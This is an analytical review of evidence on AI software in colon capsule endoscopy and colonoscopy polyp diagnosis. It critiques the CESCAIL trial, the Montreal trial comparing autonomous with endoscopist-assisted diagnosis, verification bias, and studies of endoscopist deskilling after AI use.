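The protocol had named standard reading as the reference standard. The AI pathway could never have outperformed standard reading under that rule, because every polyp that only the AI pathway found would have counted as a false alarm. The final analysis used an expert panel instead, which is fairer. It is unclear from the abstract whether the panel watched whole videos or reviewed only what the readers had reported. If it reviewed only the reported findings, as in the ARTIC trial, a polyp that both pathways missed would have counted as healthy bowel.

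The confidence intervals are about as wide as expected for a simple proportion of 673 patients, so "accuracy" probably means the share of patients classified correctly. If so, AI-assisted reading misclassified roughly 27 patients and standard reading 61. A single accuracy figure does not separate missed polyps from false alarms, and the abstract gives neither sensitivity nor specificity per patient. In *Conference Report*, an account of a capsule symposium held in September 2025, Agache, Olesen and colleagues (2026) report that the AI pathway had higher sensitivity but also led to more colonoscopies because of false positives. Only the standard report determined care, so these were presumably colonoscopies that the AI reports would have triggered.

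It is also unclear how much time the pathway saves. The abstract's conclusion refers to "clinician reading times", and the 8.7 minutes may not include the nurse's work. If they don't, the pathway still frees senior clinicians, who are the scarcer staff, but the saving in total labour is smaller, possibly much smaller. The protocol also limited the time comparison to patients who joined the study before their examination, because older records often lacked reading times.

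Two further points would need a full paper to settle. First, the protocol allowed the developers to adjust the algorithm after a first stage with 118 patients. If those patients are among the 673, part of the test was not independent. Second, the protocol lists one of the abstract's ten authors as the company's director and another as an employee, although it put the academic team in charge of the analysis.

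### Which polyps the AI pathway found

The team also compared the pathways on 1,803 individual polyps, using odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that AI-assisted reading had better odds of finding the polyp. The ratio was 2.27 for polyps under 10 mm and 0.88 for larger ones (10 mm or more), which the team treated as no difference, and AI-assisted reading met the test for non-inferiority. The pathways also did not differ significantly for polyps on stalks, flat lesions that spread sideways or sessile serrated lesions (flat growths that are easy to overlook). The AI pathway did better on both sides of the colon, but its advantage was smaller on the right (1.66) than on the left (2.36). The abstract gives no confidence intervals for these ratios.

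The AI pathway was not clearly worse for lesions of any size, shape or site, but it lost its advantage for some of the lesions that matter most. The largest gain, with a ratio of 5.4, was for hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless. Triantafyllou, Tziatzios and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Values of Artificial Intelligence in Colon Capsule Endoscopy*, class small ones in the left colon as insignificant and recommend no follow-up. According to the same statement, sessile serrated lesions give rise to 15–30% of bowel cancers, and colon capsules detect only about a third of those larger than 10 mm. On this evidence, the AI pathway did little to improve detection of these lesions.

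Accuracy for polyps that needed a follow-up procedure also rose, so the extra findings were not all trivial. A likely explanation is that size is not the only reason for a colonoscopy. Several small polyps, or one of 6 to 9 mm, can be enough, and the AI pathway was better at finding these.

### The parts of a read that are not detection

AiSPEED detects polyps, and CESCAIL evaluated the pathways on polyps. The protocol left out conditions including inflammatory bowel disease, abnormal blood vessels and infection, although a clinician reading a patient's video would be expected to report them. Besides finding polyps, the reader has to establish where the capsule was, whether it filmed the whole colon, how clean the bowel was, how large each polyp is, whether two sightings are of the same polyp, and what should happen next.

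The European project AICE (short for AI in capsule endoscopy) is developing software for many of these tasks. Triantafyllou and colleagues, writing for its consortium, proposed a minimum standard for each one. They arrived at the figures by structured voting among clinicians, engineers, patient representatives and an ethicist, and describe them as targets for research. (Their statement, from August 2026, still calls the CESCAIL results pending, although three of its contributors also wrote the 2025 abstract.)

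| Part of the read | Proposed minimum for software |
|---|---|
| Finding polyps of 6 mm or more | Sensitivity and specificity of 90% |
| Recognising landmarks and segments | 90% agreement with an expert panel |
| Judging how much of the colon wall is visible | 90% agreement with an expert panel |
| Measuring a polyp | Within 2 mm in 80% of cases |
| Recognising one polyp seen twice | As good as an experienced reader |
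| Choosing the next step | As good as experienced clinicians |
| Sorting reports by urgency | 90% correct |
| Writing the report | 95% correct |

Detection is by far the best-tested task. One network described by Triantafyllou and colleagues had a sensitivity of 97.1% and a specificity of 93.3%. But they caution that several such studies used selected images, without the blur, stool and half-hidden lesions of a complete video. CESCAIL used complete videos, but two people corrected the software's output.

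**Landmarks** show which part of the colon the capsule is in, and so where a colonoscopist should look for the polyp. One program identified the colon's bends with 86% accuracy. *The Role of Video Capsule Endoscopy in Hereditary Polyposis Syndromes*, a 2025 review, mentions another that placed the capsule in one of four parts of the colon and agreed with physicians 77% of the time on average. These results are hard to judge because the trained readers in a study by Schelde-Olesen and colleagues agreed with each other on landmarks only 51% of the time. Software can't reliably reach 90% agreement with experts unless the experts first agree with each other. An older version of Medtronic's viewing program plotted the capsule's path from its radio signal, but later versions lack this feature, and software working from the images alone cannot yet replace it.

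**Completeness** depends on whether the capsule travelled through the whole colon and whether it had a clear view of the wall. In CESCAIL, 77.1% of capsules left the body before the battery ran out, and standard readers judged 78.1% of bowels clean enough. Depending on how often the two problems coincided, between 23% and 45% of examinations failed on at least one of these measures. For those patients, a normal result from a program that only detects polyps would give little assurance that the colon had none. Pilot programs have matched experts at estimating how much of the wall is visible, but nobody has confirmed this in large studies across several hospitals.

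CESCAIL provides direct evidence on **cleanliness**. A reader who jumps from one flagged image to the next cannot tell how clean the rest of the bowel was, so software also has to help assess cleanliness. Lei, Gaya and colleagues (2025), in *Inter- and Intraobserver Variability in Bowel Preparation Scoring for Colon Capsule Endoscopy*, tested one way to do this on 25 videos drawn at random from the study's complete examinations. Nine readers first watched the videos in full and gave each of three parts of the colon 0 to 3 points, depending on how much of the wall was visible. A total of 5 or less means that the examination is inadequate. Between 8 and 24 weeks later, eight of them scored the videos again, using a timeline of computed cleanliness and the six dirtiest images from each part.

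With the software's help, scores fell by an average of 1.46 points (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 1.58), more than the one point the team had set as the largest acceptable difference. Agreement between readers also fell, from 0.90 to 0.69 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. It dropped from 0.88 to 0.56 among less experienced readers and only from 0.90 to 0.87 among experienced ones, though both groups showed a clear drop when the team resampled the scores to allow for the small sample.

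Lower scores are not surprising under this method, because a person who sees only the worst images will think the bowel dirtier than one who has watched the capsule drift back and film the same stretch from a better angle. The error is on the cautious side, since it leads to an unnecessary colonoscopy rather than a missed cancer, but too many unnecessary colonoscopies would defeat the purpose of the capsule.

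The algorithm had looked better in earlier testing. In *AI-Assisted Evaluation of Colon Cleanliness in Capsule Endoscopy Videos*, Gilabert, Malagelada and colleagues (2025) compared it with physicians on ten-minute clips from 52 videos. Agreement was 0.586 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, slightly above the 0.546 they report for the physicians themselves. Scoring a whole video without a clinician is much harder. In a study that Lei and colleagues summarise, a different program did this, and its agreement with readers was close to chance, at 0.02 to 0.17.

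**Size** matters because 10 mm is a common threshold for giving a patient priority. Polyps are hard to measure from capsule images because the images have no scale, the capsule's distance from the polyp varies, and the colon is not inflated as it would be for a colonoscopy. Most sizing programs are still in development, and their makers have tested them only on old recordings, some of them from colonoscopies. The proposed standard allows an error of 2 mm, so a program that meets it could still record a 9 mm polyp as 11 mm and move the patient across the threshold.

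**Recognising when the same polyp appears twice** is necessary because the capsule has a camera at each end and can move backwards. Counting a polyp twice may send a patient for a colonoscopy they don't need, or leave the colonoscopist searching for a second polyp that isn't there. *The Future of Minimally Invasive GI and Capsule Diagnostics (REFLECT), October 2024* mentions promising AICE results on polyp matching, but two years later Triantafyllou and colleagues, writing for the same project, found no tool for this task in research or clinical use. The earlier work may have matched capsule polyps with colonoscopy polyps, which is a different task.

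**The recommendation** draws on all these parts, so errors in any of them carry through to it. It also depends on information not in the video. Triantafyllou and colleagues give the example of a patient with an incomplete capsule examination and a lot of blood in the stool test, who needs urgent investigation even if no image shows anything wrong. Human readers are also a weak benchmark here. *Artificial Intelligence in Colon Capsule Endoscopy*, a 2022 systematic review, cites a study in which both experts and beginners agreed poorly on who needed a follow-up colonoscopy. No study has yet validated a written report that software produced in routine practice.

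Without the nurse and clinician, AiSPEED would therefore automate only the search for polyps. Someone would still have to decide whether the search had covered the colon, so the reading of the capsule would not be fully automated.

### Why false alarms come to light and misses often don't

A patient with a suspicious capsule result usually goes on to a colonoscopy, which reveals within weeks if there is no polyp. A patient with a normal result may have no further test, so a polyp missed in the reading can go undetected until the patient develops symptoms or happens to have another examination.

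This distorts any accuracy figure based on colonoscopy results. Suppose that 1,000 people swallow a capsule and 200 of them have a polyp that needs removing. The reading flags 170 of the 200, plus 80 people who have no such polyp. All 250 have a colonoscopy, which reveals the 80 false alarms. The other 750 go home, 30 of them with a polyp that needs removing. Everyone in the colonoscopy records was flagged, whether or not they had such a polyp, so the reading's sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is really 85%, and its specificity appears to be zero when it is really 90%.

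For example, Turvill (2025), in *Multicentre Study of 10 369 Symptomatic Patients*, describes 4,878 people recruited for a colon capsule in the NHS England programme. The paired comparison of capsule and endoscopy findings covers only those who needed an endoscopy afterwards. This is reasonable, since sending everyone for a colonoscopy would have defeated the point of the programme, but it provides little evidence of what the capsule missed in the rest.

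In CESCAIL the problem also affects positive results. Only standard reports led to a colonoscopy, so if the AI pathway alone found a polyp, the patient would normally have had no colonoscopy to confirm it. The AI pathway's advantage depends on these findings, and the evidence for them is the expert panel's opinion of the images.

Colonoscopy misses an average of 26% of adenomas, the most common precancerous polyps, according to Deding, Schelde-Olesen and colleagues (2025) in *Urgency for standardized protocols to improve clinical implementation of artificial intelligence*. Some apparent false alarms from a capsule will therefore be real polyps that the colonoscopist missed.

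The uneven check will probably also affect how people adjust the software. A hospital sees and pays for every unnecessary colonoscopy, but missed polyps rarely appear in its records. Staff who tune a program using the errors they know about will therefore tend to make it less sensitive. If reading were fully automated, following up patients with normal results would be almost the only way to find out that the software was missing polyps.

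### What follow-up would have to show

The CESCAIL protocol includes no follow-up. To fill this gap, researchers would have to follow patients with normal reports and compare how many later developed bowel cancer after AI-assisted and standard readings. This would take several years, because a missed polyp seldom becomes a cancer within months. They would also need an agreed rule for which cancers count as missed. Colonoscopy services have such definitions, but speakers at the symposium that Agache and colleagues describe were still calling for one for capsules.

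The number of patients matters even more. At most 198 people in CESCAIL had a normal result from the AI pathway. Even if none of them ever developed bowel cancer, the true rate of missed cancers could be as high as 1.5%. To show that the rate was below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 patients with normal results and no cancers among them.

Cancer records would not reveal missed polyps that had not yet become cancers. To find those, researchers would have to choose patients with normal results at random and get their agreement to a colonoscopy, since patients who ask for one are more likely to have symptoms. An audit that rereads the video is cheaper but cannot find polyps that the capsule never filmed. In the example above, colonoscopies for a random tenth of the 750 would find about three of the 30 missed polyps. Three cases are too few for a firm estimate, because they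 would be compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 66% to 97%.

The hospital would also need to trace each miss to its cause. In the AI pathway, AiSPEED may not have flagged the polyp, the nurse may have dismissed it, the clinician may have rejected it, or stool may have covered it. To distinguish these causes, the hospital would have to keep the software's original output and a record of which images each person opened. Without these, it could not tell after a missed cancer whether to lower the software's threshold, retrain its readers or improve the bowel preparation.

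## The Montreal trial: AI alone against AI with an endoscopist

A trial in Montreal included a group in which software worked without a clinician, which neither ARTIC nor CESCAIL did. The trial was in colonoscopy, and the software had a much narrower task, naming the type of a small polyp already in view. Colonoscopy suits this test because tissue analysis can serve as the reference standard for nearly every polyp.

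### Why the type of a small polyp matters

Adenomas and sessile serrated lesions can lead to cancer, while hyperplastic polyps, which look much like serrated lesions, hardly ever do. The type, size and number of a patient's polyps determine the surveillance interval (the time until the next colonoscopy).

Endoscopists normally remove almost every polyp they find, and a pathologist examines the tissue. Much of this work is spent on "diminutive" polyps, which measure 5 mm or less and very rarely contain cancer. *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that doctors must remove more than 2,000 diminutive polyps to prevent one case of bowel cancer.

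Optical diagnosis, which means judging a polyp's type from its appearance, could reduce this work in two ways. Under "resect and discard", the endoscopist removes the polyp and throws it away, which saves laboratory time and cost. Under "diagnose and leave", the endoscopist does not remove harmless-looking polyps in the rectum and sigmoid colon (the last stretch of the bowel), which also avoids the small risk of removal. However, nobody can check the diagnosis once a polyp has been discarded.

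Few endoscopists work this way. *White light computer-aided optical diagnosis of diminutive colorectal polyps* (2024), a study from Como in Italy, cites an international survey in which 84% did not. The Montreal researchers, quoted in Healio's *Autonomous AI bests AI-assisted endoscopists in optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps*, report that most say they fear getting the diagnosis wrong. Reliably accurate software would remove that obstacle.

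### The PIVI thresholds

The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has set two thresholds for optical diagnosis, known as PIVI (Preservation and Incorporation of Valuable endoscopic Innovations):

- To leave polyps in place, the negative predictive value must be at least 90%. This is the share of polyps labelled "not an adenoma" that really are not adenomas. At exactly 90%, one in ten of the polyps left behind would be an adenoma.
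- To discard polyps, agreement on surveillance intervals must be at least 90%. This is the share of patients who would get the same interval from the optical diagnosis as from the laboratory result.

The second figure depends on the follow-up guideline as well as on the diagnosis. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted optical diagnosis for the resect-and-discard strategy in clinical practice* (2023), known as the ABC study, the same diagnoses gave 97.4% agreement under European rules and 92.6% under American ones. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy instead asks for 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity to leave polyps in place, and 80% for both to remove and discard them.

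### The trial and its result

Djinbachian, Haumesser and colleagues randomised 467 patients who came for a planned colonoscopy at one Montreal hospital (*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence vs Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Human Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps*, 2024). In one group, the label that Fujifilm's CAD-EYE software gave each polyp of 1 to 5 mm counted as the diagnosis. In the other, the endoscopist saw the label and then made the diagnosis. Laboratory analysis of the tissue was the reference standard in both groups. Fujifilm supported the trial but had no role in its design or analysis, according to The Hospitalist's *‘Automatic’ CADx in Colonoscopy*.

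| | Software alone | Endoscopist who had seen the software's label |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 238 | 229 |
| Polyps of 1 to 5 mm | 158 | 179 |
| Accuracy (95% confidence interval) | 77.2% (69.7 to 84.7) | 72.1% (65.5 to 78.6) |
| Accuracy, high-confidence diagnoses only | 77.2% | 75.5% |
| Sensitivity for adenomas | 84.8% | 83.6% |
| Specificity for adenomas | 64.4% | 63.8% |
| Agreement on surveillance interval (95% confidence interval) | 91.5% (86.9 to 96.1) | 82.1% (76.5 to 87.7) |

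Like ARTIC, this was a non-inferiority trial. The abstract claims non-inferior accuracy but does not state the margin, so readers have to judge the result from the confidence intervals. These intervals imply that the software could have been from about 5 percentage points less accurate than the endoscopists to 15 points more accurate. That would satisfy a margin of 10 points but only just satisfy one of 5.

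The abstract's P value of .86 doesn't settle the matter either, because a successful non-inferiority test gives a small P value. A value of .86 is about what a test of whether the software was worse would give, and failing to show that it was worse is weaker evidence than showing that it was not much worse.

The five-point difference in accuracy probably reflects the mix of polyps in each group more than skill. Sensitivity and specificity were almost the same in both groups. The published percentages imply that about 71% of the polyps in the software group were adenomas, against 61% in the other group. Both the software and the endoscopists were better at recognising adenomas than other polyps, so the mix favoured the software. With the same mix in both groups, the software would have been about one point more accurate at telling adenomas from other polyps. In *Computer-aided diagnosis of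 colorectal polyps*, a review of whether such software should assist or act alone, Mori and Hassan (2025) call the software's accuracy "superior" based on 77% against 72%, but the trial does not support that conclusion.

The difference in surveillance intervals, however, was statistically significant (P = .016), and it is why the trial attracted attention. According to The Hospitalist, Djinbachian and colleagues concluded that human intervention "could lead to worse outcomes".

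### How removing the endoscopist improved the intervals

CAD-EYE has two labels, neoplastic (which in practice means adenoma) and hyperplastic. The endoscopists could also label a polyp a sessile serrated lesion, which calls for an earlier follow-up colonoscopy than a hyperplastic polyp does. Because the software lacked this third label, only the endoscopists risked setting too short an interval by giving it to a polyp that the laboratory found to be hyperplastic.

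Suppose that 100 patients each have one small polyp that is not an adenoma, and that 95 of the polyps are hyperplastic and five are serrated lesions. Software that labels every polyp hyperplastic is right 95 times. An endoscopist who suspects a serrated lesion in 15 patients, and is right about three, makes 12 false calls and misses two lesions, so 86 diagnoses are correct. The software is nine percentage points more accurate, although it recognised none of the serrated lesions and the endoscopist recognised three.

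Soon after the trial appeared, Douglas Rex, an endoscopist at Indiana University, raised this objection in *Autonomous CADx Program Outperformed Experienced Endoscopists in Assigning Postpolypectomy Surveillance Intervals*. He notes that 16.2% of the endoscopists' intervals were too short, compared with 7.1% of the software's, and that most of the excess seems to have come from predictions of serrated lesions. He calls the software's advantage an artefact of allowing those predictions. He adds that no classification system lets an endoscopist reliably tell these lesions from hyperplastic polyps at this size, and that no software can do it either.

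Intervals that were too long are the dangerous mismatches, because a cancer may grow in the meantime. Subtracting the short intervals from all the mismatches gives a rate of 1.4% for the software and 1.7% for the endoscopists. The endoscopists' extra errors would therefore have led to unnecessary colonoscopies rather than late diagnoses.

Later data from the same hospital support Rex's account. *Human-Machine Interaction in Optical Polyp Diagnosis* (Dubois, Jalal and colleagues, 2026) examined 754 polyps under 10 mm for which endoscopists had accepted or rejected the software's label. Endoscopists wrongly chose serrated lesion in 29.5% of cases where they rejected a correct "hyperplastic" label and 23.4% of cases where they rejected a correct "neoplastic" label.

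"Artefact" may be slightly too strong. Endoscopists do suspect serrated lesions in practice, and if they are usually wrong about small ones, the extra colonoscopies are a real drawback. But a hospital could avoid those colonoscopies without removing the endoscopist, by limiting optical diagnosis to the software's two labels or by sending suspected serrated lesions to the laboratory, although the trial tested neither option.

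Software that never labels a polyp as a serrated lesion also works only where pathologists seldom find such lesions. They made up 1.7% of the diminutive polyps in Como and 3.1% in a later Montreal study. The Danish study by Lagström and colleagues included larger polyps, and 89 of its 772 polyps (11.5%) were serrated lesions without dysplasia, more than were hyperplastic. The software would do much worse there on any measure that counted serrated lesions separately.

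The endoscopists' figure of 82.1% is not stable either. *Computer-assisted optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps up to 10mm* (Oleksiw, Taghiakbari and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data from the trial's project and found 89.5% agreement with AI assistance for polyps up to 5 mm and 94.6% for polyps up to 3 mm, the only size group that met the threshold. The reanalysis covered 313 patients with assisted diagnosis, more than the trial's assisted group, so the two figures do not come from the same set of patients. If 89.5% is the more accurate figure, most of the software's advantage disappears.

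### Non-inferior to a modest standard

The endoscopists in the trial misclassified more than a quarter of the polyps. The software did about as well: it misclassified 23% of the polyps and missed about 15% of the adenomas. Its specificity of 64.4% is well below the European standard of 80%. Non-inferiority means only that replacing these endoscopists with the software would not have made accuracy much worse. To show that the software is safe enough to replace the laboratory, researchers would have to compare it with the laboratory and with a fixed standard that does not depend on how well the endoscopists perform.

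The conference abstract *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence versus AI Assisted Human Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* (2024) reports that the software reached the thresholds both for discarding polyps and for leaving them in place. The estimate for discarding, 91.5%, is above the threshold, but its confidence interval goes down to 86.9%, so the true figure could well be below the threshold.

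For the decision to leave polyps in place, the reported negative predictive value was over 90% in the rectum and sigmoid colon but only 63% across the whole colon. The values differ because a "not an adenoma" label is more often right where adenomas are rare. With the sensitivity and specificity in the table, the negative predictive value exceeds 90% when fewer than about a third of the polyps are adenomas. Adenomas are usually less common in the rectum and sigmoid, but their share also depends on which polyps researchers count, so the same software could pass the 90% threshold in one study and fail it in another. In Como, 70% of the polyps from the left side of the colon and the rectum were adenomas, because the endoscopists had left out tiny rectal polyps that were obviously harmless. In an earlier study that included such polyps, the share was under 20%.

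The trial was also too small to reveal rare but serious errors. Huang, Dimbu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic performance and agreement of auditors*, examined recordings from the same project and found high-grade dysplasia, an advanced precancerous change, in two of 487 diminutive polyps. Three experts who reviewed the recordings missed both. At that rate, fewer than one such case would be expected among the 158 polyps in the software group.

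Some of the software's apparent errors may be mistakes by the laboratory. Huang and colleagues cite a study of polyps up to 3 mm that experts had confidently called adenomas. Pathologists reported up to 15% of these as normal tissue, perhaps because the samples broke up or were cut in the wrong place. Such mistakes would affect the endoscopists' results equally, so they do little to change the comparison between the groups.

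### Studies in which the endoscopist did better

In the Como study, 11 endoscopists assessed 480 diminutive polyps with a different program, Medtronic's GI Genius. The software labelled each polyp "adenoma", "non-adenoma" or "no prediction", and the endoscopist then gave a diagnosis.

| | Software alone | Endoscopist with software, high-confidence diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps analysed | 374 | 376 |
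| Sensitivity | 97.0% | 94.8% |
| Specificity | 38.1% | 58.9% |
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 83.0% |

The endoscopists raised the specificity by 21 points and lost about two points of sensitivity. Experts in optical diagnosis gained the most, with an accuracy of 85.8%, while non-experts reached 80.1%, no better than the software alone. (The confidence intervals for the two groups overlap, so the difference between them is uncertain.)

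Two features of the study help explain why human input looked so much better than in Montreal. The software had a specificity of only 38%, which left many errors for the endoscopists to correct. The endoscopists also chose only between adenoma and non-adenoma, and serrated lesions counted as non-adenomas, so they could not make the error that worsened the Montreal endoscopists' results so much.

However, the comparison somewhat favoured the endoscopists. The software worked in white light, while they could switch to blue light, which brings out surface detail. The software's score covers every polyp it labelled, while the endoscopists' score covers only the polyps they felt sure about. No endoscopists in the study worked without the software, so it cannot show whether they improved on the software's answers or simply made their own.

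The ABC study is more relevant to the Montreal trial because it used CAD-EYE. Endoscopists using the software achieved a negative predictive value of 91.0%, just above the threshold. The software alone reached 86.7%, according to Lagström and colleagues. Mori and Hassan list a sensitivity of 88.6% for endoscopists both with and without the software, and 81.9% for the software alone.

Newer versions have not clearly solved the problem. Lagström and colleagues tested the third generation of GI Genius alone on 184 diminutive polyps from the rectum and sigmoid. Its specificity was 33% and its negative predictive value 74%. They also cite a study in which GI Genius alone had a specificity of 93.2%. Because results differ this much across versions of one product, a hospital can't assume a published figure will hold for its own patients.

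### Accepting a diagnosis only when both agree

The Montreal group has also proposed a compromise in which the diagnosis shared by the software and the endoscopist replaces the laboratory's, and only polyps on which they disagree go to the laboratory. Oleksiw, Djinbachian and von Renteln (2025), in *Implementation Strategies to Optimize Diagnostic Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Optical Polyp Diagnosis*, applied this rule to existing data. The software and the endoscopist agreed on 326 of 439 diminutive polyps (74.3%), and their diagnosis was right for 82.8% of those. Endoscopists working without software were right about 76.7% of a separate set.

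A second version of the analysis, *Artificial Intelligence and Endoscopist Diagnostic Agreement as a Framework* (2025), reports slightly different numbers. The AI and the endoscopist agreed on 321 of 444 polyps, with an accuracy of 82.2%. Accuracy was only 35.0% for the 123 polyps on which they disagreed, so disagreement is a very good sign that a polyp should be sent to the laboratory.

The improvement over unassisted endoscopists is less convincing, because the rule removes the hardest polyps only from the assisted side of the comparison. When those polyps are included, the assisted diagnoses were right for about 69% of all 444 polyps, compared with 74.8% for the unassisted endoscopists in this version. A fairer test would also let the unassisted endoscopists send the quarter of polyps they were least certain about to the laboratory.

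An accuracy of 82% also leaves more than one in six of the accepted diagnoses wrong, with no laboratory result to correct them. Dubois and colleagues found that when the software and the endoscopist agreed, they were wrong for 10.9% of the polyps they labelled neoplastic and 31.3% of those they labelled hyperplastic. The second figure covers the whole colon and polyps up to 10 mm, so it should be lower for the polyps that an endoscopist would leave in place. Still, agreement is less reliable for the hyperplastic label, which is the one that allows a polyp to stay. Both versions of the analysis list agreement on surveillance intervals among their outcomes but report no result for it, so it is unclear whether the rule meets the threshold for discarding.

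The endoscopist also saw the software's label before giving an opinion, so the two opinions are not independent. Some of the agreement may reflect automation bias, the subject of the next section. The hospital has registered a study, listed in Tundra Space's *AI-Assisted Optical Diagnosis (CADx) for Diminutive Colorectal Polyps*, in which endoscopists will record their diagnosis before they see the software's. That would show how often the two agree independently.

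### The larger Montreal study

In February 2026 the group reported results from routine practice in a conference abstract, *Computer-Assisted Versus Unassisted Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* (Oleksiw, Medawar and colleagues, 2026). They analysed 1,827 diminutive polyps from 966 patients, collected between January 2021 and July 2025. Thirty endoscopists took part, 17 of them trainees.

| | Sensitivity for adenomas (95% confidence interval) |
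|---|---|
| Endoscopist without software | 83.8% (80.7 to 86.5) |
| Endoscopist with software | 85.6% (81.9 to 88.7) |
| Software's label alone | 76.1% (72.2 to 79.6) |

The software did not significantly change the endoscopists' sensitivity or specificity. On its own, it missed nearly a quarter of the adenomas, significantly more than the endoscopists did. In the 2024 trial, the software and the assisted endoscopists had missed about the same share.

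The study was not randomised. Endoscopists chose whether to use the software when it was available, so the patients or polyps may have differed between assisted and unassisted diagnoses, which weakens that comparison. This matters less when comparing the software's label with the assisted diagnosis, since both come from procedures in which the software was on. For sensitivity, the larger study provides better evidence than the trial does that endoscopists catch some of the software's errors, and it agrees with the ABC study.

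It does not overturn the trial's result on surveillance intervals, because the abstract reports no results on them. The endoscopists may well have found more adenomas than the software and still set worse intervals by suspecting too many serrated lesions. A single figure for interval agreement gives a missed adenoma and an early colonoscopy the same weight, although they are not equally serious for patients.

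### What the trial left to the endoscopist

In the trial, the software was "autonomous" only in labelling polyps. In the procedures that Huang and colleagues describe from the same project, an endoscopist steered the instrument and switched on the blue light. Polyp size came from the endoscopist's estimate or from a virtual scale on the screen. Size determines whether a polyp qualifies for optical diagnosis, so a sizing error could put a polyp in the wrong category before the software's label was used. The trial scored only the software's labels for polyps the team had recorded, so the software did not have to find every polyp.

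The endoscopist can also influence the label by changing the view of the polyp. In Como, the label could change during an observation as the instrument or the patient moved, or when debris blocked the view. The researchers watched each polyp for at least 30 seconds and recorded the label that appeared most consistently. In a busy clinic, someone would have to decide when the view was good enough and which label to believe. The program in the Danish study took no account of where in the colon a polyp was, although location helps determine whether it is safe to leave the polyp in place.

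The endoscopists removed every polyp and sent it to the laboratory, whatever label the software gave it. This protected the patients and supplied the reference standard. Djinbachian and colleagues say their findings suggest that autonomous diagnosis can be done "safely", but no patient in the trial had a polyp discarded or left in place because of the software's diagnosis.

In a follow-on study at the same hospital, endoscopists will discard diminutive polyps or leave them according to the software's label. This will apply to the second 102 of a planned 204 patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Using AI-assisted Optical Polyp Diagnosis for Diminutive Colorectal Polyps (AI-OD)*. Polyps in which the endoscopist sees high-risk features will still go to the laboratory. The rest will have no tissue result, so two expert endoscopists will provide the reference standard. Huang and colleagues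 tested a similar arrangement, with a third expert to settle disagreements. Judged against the laboratory results, the experts recognised 88.7% of the adenomas but only 63.8% of the other polyps.

Even in that study, an endoscopist will be looking at each polyp when the label appears and can overrule the label on safety grounds. Mori and Hassan note that this makes it hard to relieve the endoscopist of responsibility for the software's mistakes.

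## Whether the supervising clinician stays able to catch errors

A clinician who answers for the software's mistakes must be able to catch them, and can fail to do so in three ways. The clinician may never see a lesion the software missed, as can happen in selected-image reading. They may see it but defer to the software, which is automation bias. Or they may have relied on software for so long that they can no longer judge what they see, which is deskilling. Each problem needs its own remedy. For example, giving clinicians the full video does little good if they have stopped looking at areas the software hasn't marked.

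### Detection before and after AI in four Polish centres

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after. The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma (the study also counted cancers, but not sessile serrated lesions). Hospitals use this rate to judge endoscopists because a higher rate is associated with better protection against bowel cancer.

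The centres were taking part in a randomised trial in which the date determined whether the AI software was on, so the same endoscopists worked with it on some days and without it on others. The team left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software was introduced, to allow for the time endoscopists needed to get used to it.

Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points overall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell at all four centres. The drop persisted after the team adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, with an odds ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), where a value below 1 means lower odds of finding an adenoma. According to Rogelberg (2025) in *Fortune*, Romańczyk said the result was a surprise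 and suggested that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

### Patients, workload and attention

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period, and here the patients changed too. Those in the second period were younger (median age 59, against 62), which lowers detection, and more of them were men, which raises it. The analysis adjusted for age only by whether patients were under or over 60, although age was the strongest predictor of an adenoma. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in 37% of cases.

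The workload changed even more. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the analysis, counting those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The additional patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have hurried. Data on withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel on the way out, would help to show whether they hurried, but the team had none. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap and adds that it is unclear whether the trial had randomised all the later patients examined without AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

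With AI switched on, endoscopists found an adenoma in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%). The same software had raised detection by about 20% in an earlier randomised trial, so detection with AI should have been around 34% if neither the endoscopists nor the patients had changed. Instead it was slightly lower than the old rate without AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Lower-risk patients or hurried examinations would reduce detection both with and without AI, as happened here. Lost skill could also do this, because the software can only flag a polyp that the endoscopist brings into view. Carelessness confined to the days without AI would not explain the low rate with AI.

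It is also more plausible that these endoscopists became less attentive than that they forgot how to find polyps. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The 734 procedures with AI averaged only about 39 per person, plus some of the early procedures that the study excluded. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who grow used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. Adenomas go unnoticed in either case, but the distinction matters for prevention because attention can probably recover much faster than skill.

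The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The women did 27% of the later procedures without AI but account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest. Some of this may be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, although that doesn't easily explain why rates fell at all four centres. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so most of the missing adenomas were probably less dangerous. But advanced adenomas are rare enough that a modest change could have gone unnoticed.

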